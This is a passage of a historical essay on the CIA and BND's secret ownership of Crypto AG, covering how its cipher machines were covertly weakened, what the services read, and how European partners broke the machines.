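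### Siemens, Motorola and Intercom Associates

Siemens had agreed to say that it owned Crypto AG if anyone got past the Liechtenstein lawyers. This was believable because the two companies worked closely together. Siemens provided an advisory board, the Beirat, in exchange for five percent of sales, and Heinz Wagner, who became Crypto AG's chief executive in 1976, came from Siemens.

The CIA and BND planned to tell French and Swedish intelligence that Siemens was the owner. That can hardly have fooled the French, who had taken part in the original bid. The Swedes probably knew too. The Crypto Museum reports that nobody formally briefed them, but Hagelin and Nyberg were assumed to have kept them informed.

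The Siemens board also gave the Germans a way to get their ciphers into the machines. The ZfCh passed designs to Siemens, whose advisers recommended them to Crypto AG. To Crypto AG's engineers, this looked like ordinary advice from a large industrial partner.

The Americans used a CIA cover company called Intercom Associates, whose "consultants" from the CIA and the NSA advised Crypto AG's developers directly. One of them, Nora Mackebee of the NSA, visited the factory several times. The Americans could also work through Motorola. In 1974 the owners brought in the American electronics company to finish a machine that Crypto AG had struggled with for years. Motorola built the enciphering part, using an NSA algorithm, and delivered prototypes in September 1975. The US government promised to cover any losses.

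Motorola's chief executive, Bob Galvin, agreed to help with the rigging and knew that he was working for American intelligence. But according to the museum, the CIA let him wrongly believe that Siemens owned Crypto AG and that the CIA and NSA only supplied designs.

Crypto AG's executives let engineers think that the strange algorithms came from the consulting arrangement with Siemens. That did not explain why the algorithms were so weak. Wagner eventually told a few researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". As Miller reports in the Daily Herald, they took this to mean that the German government was restricting the technology, and they calmed down. Their explanation was partly right, which helped hide the CIA's role.

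### How few people knew

By the mid-1970s Crypto AG had more than 250 employees. On the board set up in 1970, only Nyberg knew about the CIA. His successors as chief executive, Wagner and then Michael Grupe, were also in on the secret, or "witting", as the services called it.

It is harder to say which engineers knew. Oskar Stürzinger, the first employee, told Reuvers and Simons in 2008 that NSA visitors sometimes kept him out of their meetings and that this made him uneasy. Reuvers and Simons later concluded that he had been fully aware of the American role. The CIA's historians wrote that Peter Frutiger, the head of research until 1977, had worked out the secret for himself. In 2020 Frutiger told a Swiss newspaper that he had actively cooperated with the CIA and NSA. Both men and the CIA had reasons to slant their accounts, so the number of employees who knew is uncertain, though it was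 clearly small.

Keeping the staff ignorant helped the CIA and BND. Salespeople who believed in the machines did not have to pretend, and the engineers' honest work made the products good enough to compete. Employees also could not reveal the secret under interrogation, as Iran found when it arrested the salesman Hans Bühler in 1992. But they could not judge the dangers to which the services were exposing them.

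The secrecy also caused problems inside the company. In August 1970, two months after the purchase, NSA visitors to Zug noticed that the engineers would modify a machine for almost any customer who asked. An engineer who thought his job was to make messages secure would try to remove any weakness he found, and if the owners overruled him too often, he would wonder why.

By the late 1970s the CIA and BND had decided they needed someone inside Crypto AG with enough standing to settle technical arguments. Swedish intelligence suggested Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor. In 1979 he travelled to Munich for what he thought was a job interview with Crypto AG and Siemens. At lunchtime a BND officer kept him behind, asked if he had heard of the ZfCh, and then asked if he now understood who really owned the company. Widman agreed to join before leaving the room. He became Crypto AG's scientific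 adviser and secretly met the NSA and ZfCh every six weeks. The engineers now received the designs from a respected colleague instead of an unexplained outside source.

### Why the Germans left

The BND already had doubts about the operation when Iran arrested Bühler. The company's profits had disappeared, and its owners would soon have to put money in. The Cold War was over, and a reunified Germany had more to lose if its European partners discovered that it had helped to spy on them. Germany also wanted to protect those partners from American industrial espionage. Former employees were talking to journalists.

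After arresting Bühler, Iran set his bail at one million dollars, which Crypto AG could not afford. The BND offered to split the cost with the CIA, which agreed on 6 October 1992. The White House overruled the CIA the next day because of the American policy against paying ransom, so the BND paid the full amount. Bühler came home in January 1993 and began telling reporters about his suspicions.

That spring BND head Konrad Porzner told CIA director James Woolsey that political support in Germany was fading. The CIA had already begun planning a buyout. The two services reached an agreement in September and signed a memorandum in December, and the CIA paid 12 million dollars in advance. In February 1994 the German shares were valued at 17.1 million. The CIA paid the balance on 30 June and received the bearer shares.

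The final price was close to 25 million francs at the exchange rate of the time, roughly 1.45 francs to the dollar. Ignoring inflation, the CIA paid about as much for half of a struggling company as the two services had paid Hagelin for all of it in 1970.

Senior BND officers blamed the politicians for giving up one of the agency's most successful operations. The CIA still had to keep Crypto AG in business, so it sent the company money through Swiss banks in ways that looked much like money laundering. The Crypto Museum notes that Switzerland was tightening its money-laundering controls at the time, under pressure from Washington.

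### Whether two owners kept each other honest

Widman, who retired in January 1995, had mixed feelings about the German departure. According to the Crypto Museum, he thought shared ownership had always been a way for the two services to keep each other "honest", and he wondered how a single owner would decide which customers got readable machines.

The CIA and BND could each block the other's choices, and did so repeatedly when they needed a new head of research. The BND also objected to selling NATO allies machines whose messages the agencies could read, and wanted those allies to get a secure version. One of its officials complained that for the Americans "in the world of intelligence there were no friends". But the objections achieved little, since six NATO countries, including Italy, still lost their access to secure machines.

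The partners were not always open with each other either. In November 1972 the NSA refused to tell the ZfCh how to break two Crypto AG machines whose ciphers dated from before the purchase. It agreed the following spring, on the condition that nobody wrote anything down. In 1973 the Germans found out that the Americans had shared the secret with the British without telling them, and a serious dispute followed. The Germans did not share their own codebreaking methods with the NSA.

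The benefits of co-ownership for Germany became clearer after it left. A BND officer recalled that the Americans then made some algorithms unreadable to the Germans. The CIA history contradicts this, but it would fit with co-ownership having protected German access. Jelto Burmeister, also of the BND, wondered whether Germany was still one of the few countries whose messages the Americans left alone.

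None of this helped Iran or Egypt. The two services disagreed about Italy because Germany cared about Italy, but both wanted to read Iranian messages, so neither had reason to restrain the other. Even where the BND objected, it could not carry out its most effective threat, telling the customer, without exposing its own part in the operation and losing its own access. It could only argue or leave quietly. When it left, the customers did not learn that the BND had been an owner, let alone that the CIA was now the only one.

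Joint ownership might have protected customers better if one of the owners had been on their side. A Soviet share in Crypto AG, for example, would have made it much harder to rig the machines sold to Moscow's friends. But even rival owners could have agreed to read the messages of countries neither wanted to protect, in which case India or Indonesia would have been no safer than under allied owners.

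## How the machines were weakened without looking weak

Whoever owned Crypto AG, a deliberately weakened machine had to get past the company's own engineers and its customers, some of whom had specialists to test it. After the mathematician Kjell-Ove Widman joined the company in 1979, the CIA and the BND agreed on rules for a rigged algorithm. Miller's article in the Daily Herald quotes these rules from the BND's oral history. The weakness had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

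### What makes a weakness deliberate

A backdoor is a deliberate weakness or hidden behaviour that benefits someone who knows about it. In most of Crypto AG's readable machines, the backdoor was a weak algorithm. The NSA or the German cipher authority, the ZfCh, supplied a design it knew how to break, while the customer believed nobody could.

An unintended flaw can look exactly like a deliberate one. An eavesdropper can use a pattern in the keystream whether the designer overlooked it or put it there on purpose, and a customer cannot tell which from a circuit diagram. Some products have both kinds of weakness. The Crypto Museum notes that all voice scramblers are inherently insecure, but the ZfCh had also designed Crypto AG's CRM-008 scrambler to be readable.

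A restricted export version is a weaker model that the seller reserves for certain countries. The seller can be open about this, so that the buyer knows a better model exists and can decide what to entrust to the weaker one. Hagelin's C-52 was a borderline case. It had its own name and a simpler mechanism than the CX-52, but the company avoided mentioning the CX-52 to the countries that could not have it.

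A machine can also hide its key in the message it transmits, so anyone who knows where to look can decipher the message without breaking the algorithm. Almost none of Crypto AG's machines worked this way, although people often say they did.

### The CX-52 and its short cycles

The CX-52, Hagelin's best machine of the 1950s, produced its keystream with six wheels and a drum. In *The Hagelin Cryptographers C-52 and CX-52*, Wessel (2021) compared surviving machines with factory brochures and parts lists to determine how the different models worked.

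Each wheel has a ring of between 25 and 47 pins, and the operator makes each pin active or inactive as part of the key. The drum holds 32 sliding bars. When the operator pulls the handle, a lever at each wheel pushes some of the bars sideways if the pin in front of it is active. Small lugs on the bars, which the operator also sets, determine which bars move. The printing wheel turns one place for every bar that has moved, so the machine combines the letter with the number of displaced bars.

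The wheels then turned to bring new pins into position. On the M-209 every wheel moved one place per letter. On the standard CX-52 the bars also drove the wheels, and each wheel moved anywhere from zero to five places, depending on the pins and lugs. This irregular movement defeated the methods that American codebreakers had used on Hagelin's earlier machines.

It also made the machine hard to use safely. The wheels eventually return to an earlier position, and the keystream then repeats. An eavesdropper who has two stretches of ciphertext made with the same keystream can subtract one from the other. This cancels the keystream and leaves the difference between two pieces of ordinary language, which is much easier to untangle. On the CX-52, the length of the cycle depended on the settings, and an operator could unknowingly choose settings that gave a short one.

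The cipher board of the Norwegian armed forces saw this problem in 1952. The Crypto Museum's *Hagelin CX-52* summarises the board's report, which Norway declassified in 2020. After six weeks of study, the board told its NATO partners that the machine was unfit for practical use. Short cycles were easy to produce, and the board knew of no method for finding a key that would guarantee a long one. It had probably examined a prototype, so Hagelin may have corrected some of the faults before selling the machine.

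Nothing suggests that Hagelin built the short cycles into the CX-52 on purpose. With well-chosen settings the machine was very strong, and the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology describes its encryption as powerful even in the computer era.

### The CX-52M

Peter Jenks of the NSA designed a version that always had a long cycle, the CX-52M. It used six wheels with 47 pins each, and five of the bars moved the wheels according to a lug pattern that the customer was not allowed to change. Wessel found the rule in Crypto AG's own instructions:

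- Wheel one moves one place for every letter.
- Wheel two moves one place if the pin on wheel one is active.
- Wheel three moves one place if the pin on wheel one or wheel two is active.
- The pattern continues up to wheel six, which moves if any of the other five wheels shows an active pin.

This gives a long cycle. After 47 letters, wheel one is back at its starting position and wheel two has moved as many places as wheel one has active pins. Because 47 is prime, the two wheels return to the start together only after 47 such rounds, unless all the pins on wheel one are in the same state. Each further wheel multiplies the cycle by 47, so six wheels give a cycle of 47⁶ letters, or about 10.8 billion. Enciphering that many letters at a constant rate of one a second would take about 340 years.

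A customer could check the stated length of the CX-52M's cycle and find that it was correct. But a long cycle only prevents repetition. According to the Crypto Museum, the NSA could predict the cycle, so the CX-52M was weaker than the machine it was supposed to improve on.

Exactly how the NSA exploited it is not public, and Wessel does not analyse the machine's strength mathematically, but the rule offers a clue. Wheel one moves with complete regularity, and wheel two's movement depends only on wheel one, so an eavesdropper might be able to work through the wheels in order. The later wheels also move more regularly than they seem to. Wheel six stands still only when the other five all show inactive pins, which happens about once in 32 letters if about half the pins on each wheel are active. The rest of the time it moves one place, much like a wheel on the old M-209.

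Hagelin knew about the weakness and kept quiet. Crypto AG advertised the CX-52M as the more secure version, and customers ordered it in large numbers. The advertising was partly true, because a careless operator was now much less likely to end up with a short cycle. Some customers may even have been safer than before against an eavesdropper who did not know the NSA's method.

The Crypto Museum dates this modification to 1965 and presents it as a trial run for the electronic machines. But Wessel cites Crypto AG instructions from 1962 that already contain the rule. If that date is right, the company was selling a machine with a built-in weakness several years before it switched to electronics.

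### One name plate, several machines

Miller writes in the Daily Herald that Crypto AG always made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. With the mechanical machines, this took little work. Wessel points out that two machines with the same plate, "Type CX-52, Series D", could behave completely differently. Hagelin and Friedman had secret names for the actual models, and those names appeared nowhere on the machines.

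| Secret name | How the wheels moved | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|
| CX-52a | Each wheel by a varying number of places, from 0 to 5 | Strongest of the three |
| CX-52b | All wheels by the same number of places, from 1 to 32 | Weaker |
| CX-52c | In a fixed pattern compatible with the M-209 | Weakest |

These models differed mainly in their bars and wheels. In a January 1955 price list, a standard machine cost $590 and a standard bar cost $1. A full set of 32 bars therefore cost about a twentieth as much as the machine, so a strong machine cost hardly more to make than a weak one.

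Machines also varied for innocent reasons. A customer with many M-209s would want the CX-52c, because its M-209s could decrypt the CX-52c's messages. Other customers wanted machines incompatible with everyone else's. The French military police, for example, received a CX-52 with unusual bars, which the Crypto Museum thinks were probably meant to make it more secure and incompatible with other customers' machines. A government that discovered its CX-52 was different from a neighbour's would therefore have had little reason to be alarmed.

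The C-52 had the same housing as the CX-52 and shared many of its parts. But in the examples Wessel inspected, the discs inside the drum were slightly larger and blocked the wheels at all but two of the 32 bar positions, so a customer could not get irregular movement by ordering better bars. Crypto AG offered this machine to countries on the forbidden list, as the Crypto Museum explains, and people generally assumed that the NSA could break it easily.

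In electronic machines, the difference between a secure and a readable version was in the wiring or on a chip, where customers were even less likely to see it. In the late 1970s, 50 units of the HC-740 data encryptor came off the production line with an algorithm the NSA could not break. The company put the readable algorithm into the rest and sold the 50 secure units to banks.

Other manufacturers also made weakened machines that looked secure. In the 1980s Türkiye wanted the Aroflex, a secure machine that the Dutch company Philips had developed with Siemens for NATO. According to the Crypto Museum, the NSA, Dutch intelligence and Philips produced a special version for Turkish diplomatic messages. It looked like a genuine Aroflex, but inside it was a modified form of a weaker civilian model.

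### What the manuals left out

The same machine could protect one customer's messages and leave another's readable if the two customers received different setup advice. In 1963 the NSA and the CIA agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals for this purpose.

The C-52 shows how much could depend on a single piece of advice. Suppose that all six wheels move one place per letter. If they have 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47 pins, they return to their starting position together only after about 2.76 billion letters, because these numbers have no common factor. If all six have 47 pins, they are back at the start after 47 letters, which is less than a line of text. Wessel warns against using six 47-pin wheels with bars of this kind, and has come across a C-52 that has six such wheels. A customer whose manual lacked this warning could have chosen them in good faith. (This is an illustration. No manual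 with that particular omission has come to light.)

Surviving manuals provide some physical evidence that customers received different versions. The Crypto Museum compared two CX-52 manuals with the same document number and found that the one supplied to the French military police in 1963 gave more advice on proper use. That fits the agreement, though the difference could also be an ordinary revision. The museum states that supplying different manuals to different customers became a way to manipulate the machine's strength in the NSA's favour, but says only that some of the surviving manuals may have been rigged.

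The great advantage of this method for the owners was that it left no trace in the machine. An expert inspecting the machine would have found a sound design with badly chosen settings, and would probably have blamed the operator.

### A shift register small enough to solve by hand

By the mid-1960s Crypto AG had to move to electronics or lose business to competitors whose machines the NSA could not read. Its engineers had almost no experience with electronic circuits. Jenks realised that if the NSA designed the circuit, a shift register could produce output that looked random but that the agency could still break.

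Shift registers were not suspicious in themselves. The Crypto Museum lists machines by Gretag, Datotek, Siemens and TST Timmann that used linear ones. A linear register makes each new bit only by adding bits it already holds, counting 1 + 1 as 0.

A very small register shows why this is dangerous. It is an illustration and not one of Crypto AG's algorithms. The register has four cells, which start as 1 0 0 0. As each leftmost bit drops out into the keystream, the circuit fills the empty cell on the right with the sum of the two bits that were furthest left before the move. The output is:

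1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1

The sequence repeats after these 15 bits. No linear register with four cells can go longer without repeating, because four cells can hold only 16 patterns, and a register full of zeros produces only zeros. The sequence has eight ones and seven zeros, so someone who only counted them would find nothing wrong.

Now suppose that an eavesdropper guesses the beginning of a message and recovers the first eight bits of keystream, 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1. She knows that the register has four cells, but not what they contained or which of them the circuit adds. The first four bits are simply the starting contents. Let a, b, c and d stand for the cells from left to right, with the value 1 if the circuit uses that cell in the sum and 0 if it does not. The other four bits then give her one answer each:

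| Contents of the register | New bit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 | 1 | a = 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 | 0 | d = 0 |
| 0 0 1 0 | 0 | c = 0 |
| 0 1 0 0 | 1 | b = 1 |

The circuit therefore adds the two leftmost cells, and she can calculate the rest of the keystream for as long as the message lasts.

The same approach works for larger registers. To reconstruct a linear register with n cells, an eavesdropper needs 2n bits of keystream. For 16 cells, whose cycle can be as long as 65,535 bits, she needs 32 bits, or about seven letters in the five-bit code that teleprinters used. With 100 cells the cycle can exceed 10³⁰ bits, but 200 bits are still enough to reconstruct the register.

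Competent designers therefore combine several registers nonlinearly. A designer who wants the machine's messages to be readable can do the same but leave a relation between the key and the output that only an insider knows to look for.

Published descriptions of Jenks's method are vague and differ from each other. Miller writes that the circuit would repeat itself at intervals short enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. The Crypto Museum's *H-460* describes a sequence that looked random but was more or less predictable. These could be two different weaknesses, since a sequence can be predictable without repeating, as the small register shows. We can't tell which description is more accurate without the algorithm.

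### How a weakness shortens the search

The H-460, Crypto AG's first electronic model, used a basic key of 25 letters, which allows up to about 10³⁵ combinations, too many for anyone to try. A careful buyer might have asked how many keys the machine had, but a large number protects a message only if an eavesdropper has no better method than trying them one by one.

Suppose a hypothetical cipher, again not one from a real Crypto AG machine, has a 64-bit key, and a computer can test a billion keys a second. Trying all 2⁶⁴ keys would take about 585 years. But if an insider can use a hidden weakness to work out 24 bits of the key from the intercepted message, only 2⁴⁰ keys remain, and the computer can try them all in about 18 minutes. The customer still sets a 64-bit key, and the ciphertext still looks random.

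The designer can also decide how much work to leave for the codebreakers. If the weakness reveals only 14 bits, 2⁵⁰ keys remain. One computer would need 13 days to try them, but a thousand computers would need only about 19 minutes. A service with a lot of computing power could therefore use a subtler weakness, which would also keep out eavesdroppers with less computing power. This mattered to the two partners because the NSA had a large array of supercomputers, while the ZfCh did not get its first until 1985 and had to rely on clever programming.

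### The H-460

The NSA delivered the first algorithm for the H-460 in March 1965, but Crypto AG needed years to build a machine around it. Miller says the company launched it in 1967, while the Crypto Museum dates its introduction and first deliveries to 1970. The original version had five circuit boards, each the electronic equivalent of one cipher wheel.

The Italian army ordered 280 of the machines but returned the first 82 because changes in temperature and vibration disrupted the electronics. This fault was unintentional. The ZfCh had the machine redesigned with help from Siemens, and Crypto AG released it again in 1972.

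These accidental faults probably made the deliberate weakness easier to hide. A company that had already taken back dozens of unreliable machines could plausibly blame poor engineering when a customer complained about the cipher.

After two customers found the weakness in the algorithm, Crypto AG recalled the machines and installed a new algorithm in 1977. Dave Frasier of the NSA had designed it, and each country received its own variant. The circuit board in the museum's machine is hand-wired so densely that the connections are hard to trace. The variants gave customers some protection, because a government could not use its own H-460 to decipher a neighbour's messages. The NSA could still read all the messages, though doing so took more effort.

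No full description of the H-460's algorithm is available. Cuban intelligence gave East Germany an analysis of the machine in 1988, but the museum is still asking for a detailed description of any version. The claim that the NSA built in a weakness therefore rests on the leaked histories and on what engineers and customers found, not on a published examination of the circuit.

### Whether the machines sent out their keys

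In 1998 the journalist Wayne Madsen wrote in the magazine CovertAction Quarterly that Crypto AG's machines transmitted the secret key along with the ciphertext. If so, the NSA would only have needed to extract the key. The Crypto Museum considers the rest of his article accurate but rejects this claim. In general the backdoor was a weaker algorithm, and codebreakers still needed considerable computing power. Miller also writes that the NSA did not program the machines to reveal their keys.

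The museum names one exception, the CSE-280, a military radio with digital voice encryption that Crypto AG introduced in the early 1970s. Its users included the Syrian army. When a soldier pressed the button to speak, the encryptor first sent a new sequence of bits, and the receiving radio had to synchronise with that sequence before it could reproduce speech. According to the museum's history of the operation, the sequence also contained the key in hidden form.

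A device that leaked its key in its own transmissions would be using a covert channel, a way to hide information inside output that looks legitimate. The opening sequence would be a good place to hide the key. Every transmission needs one, and because it is different each time, a listener would not expect to recognise anything in it. The user's eight dials and a second key inside the device allowed 10³² combinations, but someone who could extract the key would not have to try any of them.

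The evidence for this exception is thin, since the claim rests on a single sentence in the Crypto Museum's longer history. The museum's *CSE-280* describes the opening sequence and reports that the ZfCh built a weakness into the algorithm, but does not mention a hidden key. The claim does not necessarily conflict with Miller's statement, which is about the NSA, because the Germans designed this algorithm.

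A hidden key is a risky backdoor because any other intelligence service that discovers it can read everything with almost no effort, and the manufacturer would struggle to explain it as a mistake. A weak algorithm takes more work to exploit, but it can pass for an error.

### Repairs that kept the messages readable

Crypto AG's next family of electronic machines, the HC-500 series, went on sale in 1977. It included the desktop HC-570, the portable HC-520 and the HC-550, which the company built onto a Siemens teleprinter. A Motorola microprocessor ran the NSA's algorithm as software, so Crypto AG could change the cipher by replacing a few chips, without redesigning the machine.

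Jenks had meant this algorithm to last at least 20 years. In February 1979, when Crypto AG had sold more than 1,700 of the machines, one of its engineers found that 100 characters of known text were enough to break it. In this kind of attack, called a known-plaintext attack, the attacker can use text that is easy to guess, such as an ambassador's usual greeting. Diplomatic telegrams often contain 100 characters of predictable text, which is less than two lines of typing.

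Frasier designed a replacement that defeated the attack. For the HC-520, this was a set of three memory chips, which a skilled engineer had to solder onto the circuit board in place of the old ones. The new algorithm was considerably harder for the NSA and the ZfCh to break, but they could still do it. Frasier had designed a similar repair for the T-450, a teleprinter version of the H-460, after a complaint in 1978.

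These repairs were partly genuine, since the new chips stopped the particular attack the customer had complained about. But the owners gave up some of their advantage with each repair, so they could not keep repairing the same design for ever.

The 1979 chips were a stopgap, and Widman began work on a proper replacement soon after he arrived. From 1981 all new HC-500 machines used his algorithm. According to the Crypto Museum, it could withstand an advanced known-plaintext attack but was just as exploitable as before.

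A cipher can resist one method of attack and be weak against another. A customer's mathematicians could try the attacks they knew and find that none worked in a reasonable time. Because Widman knew how he had built the algorithm, the NSA and the ZfCh could use a method that the customer had no reason to try. The algorithm is unpublished, so it is impossible to say what that method was, or how long the weakness would have stayed hidden from a good outside expert who had the full design.

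Such experts became more common during the 1980s. Academic researchers were publishing work on ciphers, and the invention of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, had drawn wide attention to the subject. By the end of the decade, the NSA could see that it would get harder and harder to design algorithms that it could break but academics could not. Customers were also beginning to build their own equipment. Around the turn of the century, they could increasingly use public standards such as the Advanced Encryption Standard, whose full design anyone can study and try to break.

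## What the hidden owners read, and who else could read it

Before public standards and home-built equipment cut into its market, Crypto AG gave its owners access to a great deal of the world's diplomatic traffic. The leaked papers contain several measures of how much they read, which can't be compared directly because each counts something different.

### What the percentages count

| Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
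|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 percent | At times, including the 1980s | Crypto AG's share of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded | Daily Herald |
| More than half | Early 1980s | Crypto AG's share of the intelligence from the NSA's "G group" | Daily Herald |
| 57 percent | 1977 | Share of all intercepted cipher messages that the NSA could read | Crypto Museum |
| 96 percent | Around 1980 | Share of intercepted traffic from Crypto AG's electronic machines that the NSA could read | Crypto Museum |

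G group covered nearly every country outside the Soviet Union and Asia, so its figure leaves out the NSA's most important target. The 40 percent figure leaves out messages that the NSA intercepted but could not decode. The 57 percent figure accounts for those messages, but it also includes messages from other manufacturers' machines. According to an estimate in the leaked papers, the NSA would have read 29 percent or less without Crypto AG.

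Suppose the NSA intercepted 1,000 cipher messages in 1977 and read 570 of them. If it would have read at most 290 without Crypto AG, then at least 280 depended on the company. But if Crypto AG machines accounted for 40 percent of what the NSA decoded, they supplied only 228 messages, so losing them could hardly have left the NSA unable to read 280. The limit of 290 and the 40 percent share probably describe different years or different kinds of traffic, though one of them may be wrong.

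Rigging was only one reason the owners could read their customers' traffic. Around 1980 the NSA could read 82 percent of the traffic from mechanical Hagelin machines such as the M-209 and the C-52, and half of the traffic from the CX-52. The M-209 was so weak that the owners gained more from customers continuing to use old equipment than from a backdoor.

The best-known figure for a single country is 19,000 Iranian messages, but sources differ on the period it covers. The Crypto Museum writes that the NSA decrypted that many in 1988 alone, about 52 a day. According to Miller's report in the Daily Herald, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 during the whole Iran–Iraq War, which would be six or seven a day. The CIA's historians thought that the readable share of Iran's traffic would have fallen from 80 or 90 percent to below 10 percent if Iran had bought its machines elsewhere.

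Counting messages also reveals little about their value. One telegram containing a negotiator's instructions could be worth more than a thousand about visas.

### Negotiators and mediators

In September 1978 President Carter brought the leaders of Egypt and Israel to Camp David to negotiate peace, with the United States as mediator. Miller reports in the Daily Herald that the NSA was secretly monitoring the messages Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, sent back to Cairo. A mediator with this access may learn which of a delegation's refusals are final and which are bargaining positions. It can then press that delegation harder, or steer the other side away from a demand that would end the talks.

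The published accounts don't show what Sadat's messages contained or whether Carter's team used them. Israel is not on the Crypto Museum's list of targets, so Egypt was probably the only visiting delegation exposed through Crypto AG. Both delegations might have accepted a mediator they knew could read everyone's messages, but Egypt had no chance to object to this one-sided access because it didn't know about it.

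During the Iran hostage crisis, Algeria carried messages between Washington and Tehran. Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA director at the time, told Miller that both the Iranians and the Algerians were using Crypto AG devices. The Americans could therefore monitor Algeria's communications as well as Iran's.

In 1989 the United States invaded Panama, and Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, took refuge in the Vatican's embassy. The embassy's messages to Rome revealed where he was. The Vatican had no part in the fighting, but its choice of cipher machine helped the United States find a man the Vatican was sheltering. The museum's list of targets also includes the United Nations but gives no detail about what the services read there.

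### Operation Condor and what officials knew

In the 1970s the military governments of Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay ran Operation Condor, a joint campaign to abduct and kill their opponents across borders. The author John Dinges, whose work the National Security Archive (2025) cites, documented 654 victims of kidnapping, torture and disappearance between 1976 and 1980. A Buenos Aires-based unit code-named Teseo also launched 21 operations in Europe and elsewhere.

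The governments coordinated through a secret communications network called Condortel. *Thailand among countries targeted in CIA-Crypto espionage* (Miller and Mueller, 2020) describes a US Defense Intelligence Agency report that mentions the network's equipment. The members first used CX-52s, and in 1977 Argentina supplied them with a newer electronic model, the H-4605.

The last digit of that model number suggests the machine was one of the repaired H-460s. The Crypto Museum explains that Crypto AG added such digits when it installed the replacement algorithm, which the NSA could also break. Since the NSA read about half of all CX-52 traffic but nearly all traffic from the electronic machines, the upgrade probably made Condortel easier to read.

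The NSA's ability to read the network does not show that it read any particular order in time to act on it. To do that, it would have had to intercept the message, decrypt it quickly and pass it to someone with authority. The decrypted messages were still secret when Kornbluh (2020), in *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*, called for their release. He argued that they could help establish what happened to people who disappeared and serve as evidence in trials in Argentina and Chile.

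The CIA certainly knew about Condor from some source. The first declassified CIA document to name it dates from 25 June 1976, according to the National Security Archive. Another CIA memo from that year mentions instructions for American ambassadors to express serious concern about Condor's alleged assassination plans. In Miller and Mueller's reading, officials worried more about killings outside the member countries than inside them, and the CIA was anxious to protect itself from political damage.

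On 21 September 1976 a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador, and his colleague Ronni Karpen Moffitt. Kornbluh reports that the NSA resisted FBI and Justice Department requests for help. More than a year later the prosecutor, Eugene Propper, was still complaining that an agency might be withholding relevant information. This is good evidence that the NSA put secrecy ahead of a murder investigation, but not that it had read about the plot beforehand.

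Former intelligence officials defend silence in such cases. One reminded Miller and Mueller that in the Second World War the Allies sometimes let an attack go ahead because a response would have revealed that they were reading German messages. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch replied that knowledge of atrocities always creates a moral obligation and, in extreme cases, a legal one. In *Operation Rubicon*, Dobson (2020) adds that international human rights obligations were a fairly new idea in the 1970s, but she thinks the services' inaction can still be questioned.

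The wartime argument is strongest when any response would expose the source. But a government can often warn an exile, or tell a foreign ministry that it knows of a plot, without explaining how it found out. The instructions to the ambassadors suggest that American officials understood this. Miller and Mueller found no sign of a substantial American effort to expose or stop the abuses. The public documents don't show whether officials ignored specific warnings in the decrypted messages.

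### How other services learned the weaknesses

A backdoor is most valuable to its owners if only they can use it. But every Crypto AG customer had the weak algorithm inside its machine, and anyone with the design and good enough mathematicians could look for a way to break it.

The BND gave the design to several other countries. In 1976 Denmark, Sweden and West Germany formed an alliance to intercept and decipher foreign messages, mostly diplomatic ones. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. The alliance was named Maximator after a Bavarian beer that its representatives were drinking in 1979 while trying to think of a name. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) made the alliance public, drawing on three independent sources in Dutch intelligence and documents from the alliance's meetings. A few months later the Frankfurter Rundschau published a BND employee's handwritten note with details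 of two European alliances. *A unique note from the BND about European SIGINT alliances* (2020) examines that note.

The partners exchanged intercepted messages and the algorithms of weakened machines, but each normally had to work out its own method of breaking the encryption. According to Jacobs, this is common practice because it keeps a service from being given invented decryptions. An internal BND document from 2012 states that the other countries learned the cryptographic details, but the Germans did not tell them that they and the Americans owned and ran Crypto AG.

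The partners often used a correlation attack, a method that academic researchers published only in the late 1980s. A hypothetical machine with three shift registers of 20 cells each can illustrate how it works. At every step, the machine outputs the bit that at least two of the registers produce. Testing every combination of starting contents would take 2⁶⁰ trials, more than a billion billion. But the output matches any one register about three quarters of the time, so an eavesdropper with a few hundred bits of keystream can test each register separately. A wrong guess about a register's starting contents will match the keystream only about half the time, so the right one stands out. Each register has about a million possible starting contents, so testing all three takes about three million trials.

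A small service could do this. The Dutch naval codebreaking centre, TIVC, claims to have deciphered messages from almost 75 countries.

### The Falklands War

When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, its navy and diplomats were using Crypto AG's HC-550 and HC-570 machines, which shared an algorithm. The Dutch had received that algorithm from the BND and were already reading the traffic. The British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had neglected Argentina and could not read it. One of Jacobs's sources, who was directly involved, recalls that a TIVC specialist travelled to GCHQ and explained how the machines worked. GCHQ then had to find its own way of breaking the messages.

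Jacobs finds it unclear why Britain needed the Dutch, since the Americans knew the algorithm in detail. He suggests that Washington may have hesitated to take sides in the first weeks, or that GCHQ may have asked both the Americans and the Europeans, and the Dutch answered first. The Crypto Museum goes further than his article and states that the NSA refused to help. A BND author had no doubt that the method came from the Americans. The Dutch account is more specific, but it rests on one person's memory.

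During the war the Argentines realised that someone was reading their messages. They could not replace all their machines quickly, so they began changing the key every hour instead of every three days. The codebreakers now faced 72 keys every three days instead of one, and an hour's traffic might not contain enough text to break its key. The usual explanation is that a member of parliament, Ted Rowlands, revealed in the House of Commons on 3 April that Britain was reading Argentine diplomatic traffic. Another story, told in Dutch intelligence circles, is that the Argentines shot down a British pilot who was carrying information that could only have come from their messages. After the war the Argentines nevertheless accepted the company's assurances and kept buying its machines.

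The BND's history claims that the operation had an essential influence on the outcome of the war and may have decided it. Jacobs warns that most of the people who wrote the CIA and BND histories were not close to the codebreaking and sometimes gave Crypto AG too much credit. For example, the BND attributed evidence about the 1991 murder of the former Iranian prime minister Shapour Bakhtiar to Crypto AG machines, but a Dutch source told Jacobs that the messages were in a manual cipher, which TIVC had broken.

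It is also uncertain whether Libya used Crypto AG machines to send the intercepted messages that President Reagan cited after the 1986 bombing of a Berlin discotheque. The Dutch say they never saw any Crypto AG traffic from Libya, only traffic from Gretag machines. That is hard to reconcile with Miller's report that Libya was one of Crypto AG's main customers in 1981. TIVC never intercepted the messages Reagan cited, so it cannot rule out that Libya sent them on Crypto AG machines.

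### How many countries could read the machines

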